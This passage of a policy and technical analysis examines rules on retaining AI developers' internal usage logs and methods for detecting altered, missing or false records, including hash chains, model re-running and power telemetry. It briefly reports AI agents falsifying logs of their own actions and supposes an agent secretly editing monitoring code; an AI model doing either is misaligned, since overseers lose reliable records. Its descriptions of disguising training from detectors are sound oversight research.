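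The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, which are the products and tools that companies build around models. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

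Whether these rules cover a model that never leaves the company is open to interpretation. Kwon and Casper point out that the rules for models refer to placing a model "on the market", which seems to exclude internal use. But under Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal agent with tools and access to a codebase is such a system. The Act's definition of putting into service also includes a company's "own use".

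The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think using AI to speed up commercial model development doesn't qualify. Their reading seems right, though they acknowledge the boundaries are untested.

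Even on this reading, the required records are safety documents. A provider's technical documentation has to include the computing used to train the model, the training time and the energy consumed, but no equivalent requirement covers inference. Signatories of the Code keep model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and documentation of serious incidents for at least five. The European Commission's AI Office can request these documents and other information it needs to check compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines. The Office could presumably also request usage logs, but the developer may have lawfully deleted them.

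In two places, the Code comes close to requiring logs. Signatories are supposed to keep track of every stored copy of a model's unreleased weights and to check at least every six months who is authorized to access them. The Code also lists "privacy-preserving logging" of inputs and outputs as one of many options for monitoring a model after release.

### The AI Act's logging duty

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that "high-risk" systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor how the system works in practice. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the system. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period.

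The law gives a detailed list of what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database was searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

The Act classifies a system as high-risk by its intended purpose, regardless of how capable its model is. It lists fields such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, and also covers safety components of products that already have their own EU safety rules. In most of these fields, a bad decision harms an identifiable person who may later complain, and a log helps the authorities reconstruct what happened. Software development and AI research are not on the list. A developer would therefore have to keep logs if it used its model in the EU to screen job applicants, but not if it used the same model to rewrite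 its safety monitoring.

This duty isn't in force yet either. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved its start date for the listed fields from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028.

### Gaps in coverage

Kwon and Casper compared the European and American rules in January 2026, before New York's amendment and the Illinois law, and identified three gaps in how those rules treat internal use.

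California and New York both refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it, so a company can decide for itself when it has moved from experimenting with a model to relying on it. Both states also define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model that it only uses internally. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, for example whether it does consequential work or has access to sensitive infrastructure, or on the total compute used for inference. They think an inference threshold would be harder to manipulate but might not track risk closely. Another advantage of such a threshold is that a company would have to count its internal inference to know whether it had crossed it.

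Another gap is that a model can change between disclosures. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February retraining it on internal data and connecting it to new tools. If each change is minor by the company's own criteria, nothing triggers a new disclosure before the next quarterly summary. The EU's Code calls for an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gets more tools or more inference compute, but the provider again judges what is material. Kwon and Casper list continuous logging as one possible remedy, meaning auditable records of modifications, evaluations and incidents. These records would show when a model changed, but not every use of it.

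The third gap is that regulators can't independently find out which internal models exist or how a company uses them. California and New York receive summaries but have no way to check them against the underlying data. New York will have a register of large developers, but not of their internal models. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials request code, training data and model weights, but the officials would have to know whom to ask. The bill would also ban deployment without compliance, but only for systems that leave the developer's custody.

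*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. That verification is still weak for developers' internal use of their own models. Legislators could fix the scope and timing with better definitions, but a regulator can check a summary only if the underlying records exist and are accessible to the regulator.

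### Audit laws and the White House accord

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The annual audits begin in 2028.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and reports. Those rules cover internal use in nearly the same words as California's. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The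 developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report. The state agency and attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted copy.

The audit provisions don't mention usage logs, but an auditor who has to judge whether a company actually controls its internal use would have good reason to ask for them, and could report their absence as a weakness in internal controls. The audit report must describe the audit's method and the kind of information reviewed, so readers may learn whether the auditor looked at logs or only at policies.

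Illinois requires the developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years. The state defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so it is unclear how the retention period applies to a model used only inside the company. A logging rule should start the retention period on the day the record is made.

Other states are regulating the auditors first. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that gave input on some of the bills, describes two new California measures in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 starts a process for setting audit standards, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bars unregistered ones. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license auditors. As the group describes them, none of these measures requires a developer to hire an auditor or keep a log.

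At the federal level there are only promises. On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
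- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed to a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they are to form the internal teams, hire the external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. The companies are due to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a first board review by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

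Neither Mascellino's account of the accord nor the timetable mentions logs. The January standards are still the best near-term opportunity, because six companies could agree on what to log and how long to keep it without waiting for a legislature. The external auditors will have started by then and will probably want such an agreement too.

### Choosing a retention period

A retention period has to be longer than the usual delay between an event and its discovery, and leave time for an investigator to request the record and stop its deletion. A period equal to the median delay would lose the records in half the cases, so the period should be based mainly on the longer delays.

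Six months, the AI Act's minimum, would already have been too short for the January transcript that Anthropic needed in August.

Microsoft's email breach of 2023 involved a much longer delay. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of about 25 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments, by forging login credentials with one of Microsoft's own signing keys. The State Department noticed the breach in June 2023 because it was paying for a more detailed log that recorded access to individual emails. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably ended up in a crash report in April 2021, and that the hackers had later taken it through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft had not kept its logs long enough to have specific evidence of the theft.

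Six months later Microsoft conceded that it had never found a crash report containing the key. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that the company still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained it. Keeping logs longer would have let investigators test the theory, though it might not have shown how the key was taken, since the relevant event may never have been logged.

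By then the US government had set longer periods for its own logs. In August 2021 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies, in memorandum M-21-31, to keep most types of security log for 12 months in quickly searchable storage and for another 18 months in an archive. Those 30 months would have covered the 26 months between Microsoft's crash in April 2021 and the discovery of the breach. The office told agencies to keep full copies of network traffic, which take up far more space, for only 72 hours.

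The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had not reached the memorandum's most advanced level of logging by the August 2023 deadline. A rule that sets how long AI developers must keep logs would also need someone to check that the logs exist before an incident occurs.

Known delays probably understate the problem. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, an event that would otherwise have been discovered two years later may never be discovered or counted in the statistics. Wrongdoing that people conceal can also go on for years, as it did in many of Beri and Baker's whistleblower cases.

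The audit schedule also implies a minimum retention period. An auditor who starts in February 2029 to examine all of 2028 needs records that are up to 13 months old, and older by the time the audit ends. If the developer kept logs for only six months, everything before August 2028 would be missing.

Thirty months therefore seems a sensible minimum for keeping records of internal use, and five years would be better. California and New York already require developers to keep the unredacted versions of published safety documents for five years. Keeping usage logs for the same period would let an investigator check those documents against the logs. Storage would cost little compared with inference. The objections about staff privacy and theft are more serious, but they apply mainly to the text of prompts and outputs, so a legislature could set a shorter period for the text than for the metadata.

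The existing rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Record to keep | Minimum period | Does it cover internal inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published safety documents | 5 years | No log. Quarterly risk summaries only |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Unredacted versions of published safety documents | 5 years | No log. Quarterly risk summaries only |
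| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (audits from 2028) | Unredacted versions of published safety documents | 5 years | No log. Quarterly risk summaries only |
| | Unredacted audit report | While a model is deployed, plus 5 years | No log, but auditors could ask for existing ones |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Model documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market | No |
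| | Serious-incident documentation | 5 years | Only what the developer gathers about an incident |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (from December 2027) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months | Only for a high-risk purpose, such as hiring |
| White House accord (voluntary) | None specified | None | No |
| OMB memorandum M-21-31 | Federal agencies' security logs | 30 months for most types | No. It does not apply to AI developers |

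## Whether altered or missing records can be detected

A developer that keeps its logs for five years could change them at any time in that period. An investigator needs to know whether the records still match what the developer's systems first wrote, and whether the original records were true and complete.

Suppose the engineer's overnight agent altered the company's monitoring code at 2 a.m., and somebody would prefer that no auditor found out. The record could fail in four ways:

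| Failure | Example | Main defence | What the defence misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Someone edits the entry so that it names a harmless test file | Chained hashes, with the latest one lodged outside the company | Edits made before the hash leaves the company |
| Deleted | Someone removes the entry | The same hashes, which no longer fit once an entry is gone | Nothing brings the entry back |
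| False from the start | The logging software writes an invented entry | Re-running the model, and comparing the entry with other records | Wrong names and labels on genuine output |
| Never recorded | The agent works through a tool that keeps no log | Sequence numbers, independent counts and records that others hold | Jobs too small to affect a count |

Decades ago, cryptographers developed defences against changed and deleted records that take little computation. False records and events that nobody recorded are harder to defend against, because cryptography can only protect what somebody put into the log.

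### Chaining records together

A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from data. Finding two different documents with the same hash is infeasible. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) uses hashes to give digital files the advantages of a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert or remove an entry unnoticed. In its scheme, a time-stamping service includes data from earlier certificates in each new one.

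A log can use the same idea. The hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Record | Input to the hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22:04, agent starts | Entry 1 | 7f3a |
| 2 | 02:00, agent edits monitoring code | Entry 2 and 7f3a | c19e |
| 3 | 06:30, agent sends its report | Entry 3 and c19e | 58d0 |

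If someone edits entry 2, its hash is no longer c19e. Replacing c19e with the new hash changes the input to entry 3's hash, so 58d0 is then wrong too. Removing entry 2 also breaks the chain. But if someone removes entry 3, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain, so an auditor also needs to know where the chain ended.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes how to use a secret key to protect a log from an intruder who takes over the machine that writes it. The machine authenticates each entry with the key, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. The hash can't be reversed, so an intruder who gets the current key still can't forge earlier entries. A closing entry marks the end of a finished log. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key and can use it to check the whole log.

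Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that nothing protects entries written after an intruder takes over the machine, because the intruder then controls what it writes. In a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey says more generally that such logs work only if the entries are true when the machine writes them. The method is therefore useful to a developer that fears hackers or its own agents, but much less useful to a regulator that doubts the developer, since a company that controls the machine from the beginning can keep a copy of the first key.

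### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

A developer that holds the whole log could change entry 2, recompute every later hash, and present a chain with no visible flaw. Haber and Stornetta recognized this danger in their own scheme. They wrote that the only possible fraud was to prepare a fake chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

The remedy is to give the latest hash to somebody else. If a regulator received 58d0 that morning, it will notice that a rebuilt chain ends in a different hash. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) suggests printing a hash in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. It also describes how a company could chain its own accounting records and send the final hash for each period to an outside service. An AI developer could do the same with its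 inference-job records. The regulator would learn nothing about their content, and at 32 bytes a minute it would have to store about 17 megabytes a year.

The interval between hashes matters because the developer can still rewrite any record it hasn't yet lodged. Haber and Stornetta warn that a time stamp proves only that a document is not back-dated, since any amount of time may pass between writing and stamping. A company that lodged a hash daily would have up to a day to falsify its records after an incident, whereas one that lodged a hash every minute would have to falsify them almost at once.

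A dishonest developer could also keep two versions of its log and give different people hashes from different versions. To guard against this, the recipients have to compare their hashes, or the developer has to publish each hash where everyone sees the same one. Another of Haber and Stornetta's schemes uses the document's own hash to pick witnesses at random, so that its owner can't simply choose friends. If half of all possible witnesses would lie and a given document draws ten, the chance that all ten are liars is about one in a thousand.

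### Proving that one record is present

A simple chain is awkward to audit because checking one old entry can mean working through all the later ones. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving that a log of 80 million events contains a particular one might take 800 megabytes of data with a chain. Their prototype, which used a form of Merkle tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

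A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root. For four records, it looks like this:

```
          ABCD  (root)
         /    \
       AB      CD
      /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D
```

To prove that record C is in the log, the developer sends the auditor record C, hash D and hash AB. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with hash D to get hash CD, and combines that with hash AB. If the final hash matches the root that the developer lodged earlier, C was in the log at that time and nobody has changed it. The auditor does not see records A, B or D. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion records needs about 30 hashes.

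The tree can also show that records have only been added to the end of a log. Suppose the developer adds four more records, E to H. The new root is the hash of ABCD and EFGH. The auditor already has ABCD from last time, so the developer sends only EFGH. If hashing the two together gives the new root, the first four records are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

A developer using a trillion tokens a day, at an assumed 10,000 tokens per request, would log 100 million requests a day, or about 1,160 a second. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype could add 1,750 events a second on one processor core. They also describe how a log's operator can delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that nothing else was deleted. A developer could use this to discard the text of prompts after a year but keep the metadata for five.

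None of this works unless someone checks the records. Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing" and that a developer that knows nobody will check a particular hash can tamper with the events under it undetected.

### A public example

Certificate Transparency is the best-known system of this kind. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that is supposed to check who controls the site. In 2011 hackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Certificate Transparency now lets anyone look for such certificates in public logs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies logs built as Merkle trees, with proofs of presence and growth like those above. It acknowledges that a log's operator could still show different versions of the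 log to different people.

The system also deters missing records unusually well, because many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have accepted it. An authority could issue an unlogged certificate, but it would be useless for most web traffic.

A 2025 case showed that the system can expose unauthorized certificates, but only if someone checks the logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for an IP address that Cloudflare uses. The first dated from February 2024, but Cloudflare didn't start investigating until September 2025. The logs were public, and Cloudflare runs a service that monitors them for its customers, but its own alerts ignored certificates for IP addresses, and its staff misjudged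 two outside reports before acting on another. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one" because much of the software that connects to this address doesn't require proof that a certificate was logged.

The IETF's draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (July 2026) describes an arrangement closer to an AI developer's position. Each certificate authority would keep its own log, and outside parties would check it, sign it, and keep a copy if they wished. Outside parties could also co-sign an AI company's log of internal use, although they would probably hold only hashes of the records.

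### How many records to check

An auditor can't examine 100 million records a day, but a fairly small random sample is enough to catch widespread falsification. If a share *p* of the records is false, a single random check misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

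If 0.1 percent of records are false and an auditor checks 3,200 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 96 percent. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, as Cankaya and colleagues point out. The auditor must choose the sample after the developer submits the hashes. Otherwise, the developer could correct the chosen records first.

| Share of records that are false | Random checks | Chance of finding at least one |
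|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,200 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,200 | 27% |
| 3 in 1 million | 3,200 | 1% |

The bottom row should most worry a regulator interested in internal use. If the overnight agent made 300 requests on a day when the company logged 100 million, falsifying all of them would affect only three records in a million, so a random sample of the day's records would almost certainly miss them.

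The auditor has a much better chance of finding a false record by sampling a smaller group, such as requests from accounts that are allowed to change monitoring or training code. If the group contains 30,000 records, including the 300 false ones, then 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. This works only if the account names are right, since a false name could move a record out of the group.

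The formula also assumes that checking a false record always detects it. If checks detect only half of the false records they examine, the chance of finding at least one falls from 96 to 80 percent when 0.1 percent of records are false and 3,200 are checked.

### Finding what nobody logged

Sampling a log cannot reveal entries that were left out of it. If the developer omitted all 300 requests but falsified nothing else, the share of false records among the remaining entries is zero, so the formula also gives zero. Merkle proofs don't help either, because the root covers only what the developer put into the tree. To test completeness, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log.

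Sequence numbers are the simplest way to detect missing records. If a model server numbers every request on arrival, and the log goes from 4,117 to 4,119, an entry is missing. This catches a deletion by someone who can't renumber the later entries. It doesn't help if the software numbers only the entries it keeps, or if the agent used a server with no counter. A counter inside a protected chip would be harder to reset.

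An auditor can also look for large omissions by comparing the log with an independent count, such as the machine-hours on a cloud provider's bill or the energy a site used, but 300 missing requests out of 100 million are too few to detect this way.

For small jobs, records that other people hold are the best evidence. The code repository still contains the change to the monitoring code even if the inference log was altered or deleted. An auditor can pick changes from the repository and ask for the tool-call log behind each one, much as a financial auditor picks delivery notes and looks for the matching invoices. By the sampling formula, if 1 percent of the agents' code changes have no matching log, a random sample of 300 changes has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. This method can't detect missing logs for work that leaves no other record, such as asking an unreleased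 model for advice.

A stricter approach is for the model server to refuse to answer a request until the log returns a signed receipt for it, much as browsers reject certificates that lack such receipts. This would make it hard for employees and agents to use the model without leaving a record. But browser makers are mostly separate from the certificate authorities they police, whereas an AI developer controls its own model servers and could switch the rule off.

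### Re-running the model

A valid Merkle tree can contain an invented transcript. To test whether a transcript is genuine, a verifier can check whether the stated model would have produced the stated output. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed a practical way to do this in *DiFR*.

For each position in a text, a language model calculates a score for every possible next token. The software usually adds some randomness to the scores and picks the highest. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same seed can generate the same numbers. A check then takes four steps:

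1. The developer supplies the prompt, the output, the model version, the settings and the seed.
2. The verifier loads a trusted copy of the model and feeds it the prompt and recorded output together. This is often three to five times faster than generating the text, because the model can process many tokens at once.
3. At each position, the verifier adds the same random numbers to the scores and sees which token wins.
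4. If the winner is the recorded token, the position scores zero. Otherwise, it scores the gap between the winner and the recorded token. The verifier averages these scores over many tokens, with a cap so that a few extreme gaps don't dominate.

On three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. Karvonen and colleagues then deliberately introduced faults, including 4-bit quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished the compressed model from the real one with a score above 0.999, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Compression of only the model's working memory was harder to detect, typically requiring 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A completely different model should be easier to detect than either kind of compression.

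Results were weaker when the provider and verifier used different hardware. With this mismatch, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness on the largest model. Either using the same type of hardware or giving more weight to rare large gaps solved this.

A variant called Activation-DiFR also compares compressed samples of the model's internal calculations, and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. But anyone could get matching samples by feeding invented text through the right model. The token version needs more text but is better for an audit of internal use, because the main question is whether the model wrote the transcript.

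Karvonen and colleagues list some practical limits. The verifier needs the weights and the exact method of picking tokens, and they didn't test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a faster method drafts tokens for the main model to check. Several projects from 2026 try to spare developers from handing over their weights:

- In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model, so that it can't switch models later, and users have random requests audited.
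- *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has the provider store hashes of intermediate results. The client recomputes selected parts inside protected hardware.
- *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a mathematical proof that anyone can check on an ordinary processor without learning the weights or even the number of layers.

All of these methods test only whether a record is consistent. A correct re-run doesn't show who made the request, why, or whether the developer also ran something else. *FlashProve-Next* states that its proof shows possession of a valid computation, not which chip ran it. A developer could therefore run harmless work and submit that transcript in place of the record of what it actually did. The extra computing would cost at least as much as honest inference, but for one night's work that would be trivial. The code repository is a better defence against this than any re-run.

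### Why identical runs differ

Re-running is harder because the same input doesn't always give the same output. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even with the randomness switched off.

Because of rounding, the same model can produce different text when it is rerun on the same input. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, gets 100.4, and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, and then adds 100, the answer rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

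One changed token can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that two runs often agreed for hundreds of tokens but had almost nothing in common after the first difference. DiFR avoids this problem because the verifier feeds in the recorded text instead of generating new text.

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab made a model give identical output in 1,000 runs by fixing the order of addition, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). This made the model much slower. Gond and colleagues tested a popular serving program with such a mode and found that a single request needing exact repeatability cut the whole server's output by 56 percent. Their alternative generates text at normal speed, rechecks it in small blocks under fixed conditions, and redoes any block that differs. Only requests that need repeatability require this extra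 work. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) instead keep the shape of each batch of requests constant.

Some existing repeatable modes are also not fully repeatable. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the modes in two widely used serving programs, and every configuration produced mismatches on one small Google model. Their own system, which comes with a formal proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons. It was faster than one program's repeatable mode but slower than the other's, and slower than both programs at their normal settings.

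The most useful result for auditing may be that developers don't need a special mode to make inference repeatable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference repeats exactly if the verifier knows the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the server was processing together. Only the number of requests changes often, so the developer has to log just one extra whole number for each step of the model. The content of the other requests made no difference, so the verifier doesn't need to see them. Inference did not repeat exactly with a few programs for compressed models that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

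The verifier may not need the same chips as the developer. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts, bit for bit, a small model's calculation on several types of NVIDIA chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a change to how the chips calculate, which made three generations of NVIDIA hardware give identical results for the largest part of the computation. The system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the previous best method.

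With exact repetition, a check is pass or fail, and a single altered token makes it fail. Most of these tests used fairly small open models on one or a few chips, so developers would still have to show that exact repetition works on their own systems. The logs would also have to be very exact. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard instructions included the current date, so a test that ran past midnight gave different outputs for up to 37.6 percent of prompts. For an auditor to re-run a transcript after five years, the developer would have to keep the old weights and software for that long.

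### Who could tamper

The usual defence against tampering by staff is separation of duties, meaning no single person can both do something and control the record of it. Haber and Stornetta mention businesses that have more than one person handle each record for this reason. At an AI developer, the engineers who run models should not be able to edit the logs, and the administrators who run the log servers should not be able to launch model jobs. Deleting anything before its retention period ends should require approval from two departments. Any administrator who can both edit entries and compute new hashes can defeat a hash chain kept inside the company, so the hashes should go to a system that this administrator can't reach.

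AI agents need the same treatment, and many have more access than they should. An agent often works with the permissions of the engineer who started it. If it can write to the folder that holds its own tool-call log, it can rewrite that log. The agents in OpenAI's July incident had worked on falsifying the logs of their own actions. The logging software should run outside the agent's environment and send each entry to another machine before the agent gets the result of its action. Schneier and Kelsey's changing keys would still protect earlier entries if an agent took over the logging machine.

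Agents also maintain more and more of the company's code, which may include the logging software. A person should approve any change to the logging software, and the developer should lodge a hash of each version. Using a different model to review the logs would also be sensible, because two copies of the same model are probably less independent than two employees.

Executives are the hardest case because they can give orders to both departments. Separation of duties still makes a cover-up harder, since it requires more people and any of them might talk. But only hashes held outside the company can stop its leaders from quietly rewriting old logs. Schneier and Kelsey suggest having machines under different control regularly record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. If OpenAI and Anthropic did this, neither could secretly change last month's records without the other's help.

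## Whether telemetry can tell training from inference

A developer's log might list a cluster as running only inference for a month when it was actually training a new model. Matching hashes would show that nobody had altered the entry since it was written, but not that it was true. Utilization counters and power meters could expose a false entry on this scale if training and inference produce different readings. In studies from 2026 they usually do, although no study has tested this in a working data centre.

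Telling training from inference used to look harder. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for checking compliance with rules on large training runs, Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was running a training job. Under the proposal, chips would instead occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would check the snapshots against the developer's transcripts of its training runs. A snapshot that fits none of the transcripts may come from an undeclared run. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart still thought it was probably difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use and similar measurements if a government was trying to cheat. They thought temporary access to the operator's code would help by giving the verifier correctly labelled examples to learn from.

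### What a meter picks up

Training repeats three steps, and inference needs only the first. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts what comes next. In the backward pass, the software works out how much each weight contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. Finally, the software updates the weights, which mostly means moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip draws less power.

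For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much computing as inference. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as a physical constraint that disguising the workload can't remove. However, a verifier who has only power readings doesn't know how much text the chips processed, so they can't tell a little training from a lot of inference by total energy alone.

The pattern of power draw over time is more useful, because the chips in a large training run calculate and pause together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, estimate from published descriptions of data centres that this cycle repeats about once a second. The chips calculate for 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and their power draw drops by around 30 percent while they exchange results. A single chip doesn't have to wait for others, so its rhythm is much fainter. On one busy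 A100, an older NVIDIA accelerator drawing about 370 watts, the rhythm changed the power draw by only 0.4 percent.

Training also causes less frequent changes in power draw. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power measurements, includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Power dropped sharply at regular intervals, each time the software paused to save a copy of the weights.

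During inference, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which uses a lot of power, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which uses less. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes chips moving rapidly between these two phases and an idle state as traffic changes. Requests arrive at irregular times, and each server keeps adding new ones to its batch and dropping those it has finished, so nothing synchronizes the servers in a building.

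A single measurement isn't enough to tell training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 kinds of non-training work on one type of chip and measured how much calculation each did per unit of data moved in memory. For 101 of them, or 35 percent, this ratio was in the range typical of training.

### The chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses nine counters, including power, temperature, memory use, utilization and the rate at which data enters and leaves the chip. NVIDIA has built these counters into its graphics processors (GPUs), the most common AI accelerators, for about a decade. Reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip, and they contain no text, code or weights.

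The researchers recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data centre accelerator. About 62 percent of the runs were training, and the rest were inference, scientific computing, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle time. They trained a random forest, a program in which many decision trees vote on the answer, to tell from half a minute of readings whether a chip was training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, and almost as accurate with only five seconds of readings. When the researchers left one GPU model out of the training data and tested the program on that model, it still classified at least 99 percent of the undisguised work correctly, so a verifier may not need examples from every new chip.

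The researchers then took turns playing an operator who disguises training and a monitor who retrains the detector, trying 20 families of disguises over five rounds. A detector trained only on ordinary work missed some of them completely. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had been trained on, but a real monitor would also face new ones. On families held back from its training, its accuracy averaged 95.2 percent, excluding those designed with inside knowledge of an earlier detector. It caught 43 percent of one family that used such knowledge and 87 percent of another.

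A regulator would therefore have good reason to keep its detector secret. Rahman and Tajdari published theirs so that others could try to defeat it, which is right for research, but a regulator could retrain the same design on private examples.

Two results favour the monitor. When training ran on several GPUs at once, the detector caught at least 99.6 percent of it even in unfamiliar disguises, probably because the chips have to exchange so much data. On a desktop computer, the researchers also measured power at the wall socket. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work much harder, raising its power use from the usual 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts. The GPU's counters don't register this extra power, but a meter on the rack would.

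The tests covered only single machines with at most eight GPUs, whereas a large run uses thousands. They also left out servers that handle many users at once, which developers use for much of their internal inference. The researchers didn't test Google's or Amazon's chips, which Anthropic relies on heavily. The results hold only if nobody has forged the counter readings, which an operator could do on today's hardware.

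### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 accelerator to avoid depending on the operator's software. They took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The 930 ordinary recordings (510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work) covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights.

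A random forest sorted the recordings into these three classes with 97 percent accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55 percent. Accuracy was still about 95 percent with 256 times fewer readings, so a much cheaper probe might be enough.

The weight update was the most recognizable part of training, because the current falls briefly while the chip is mostly moving data. Four disguises made the pattern harder to find. The detector caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. It caught the fourth between 48 and 88 percent of the time, a 95 percent confidence range across the 17 models. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for this brief dip in current, which raised detection to at least 98 percent.

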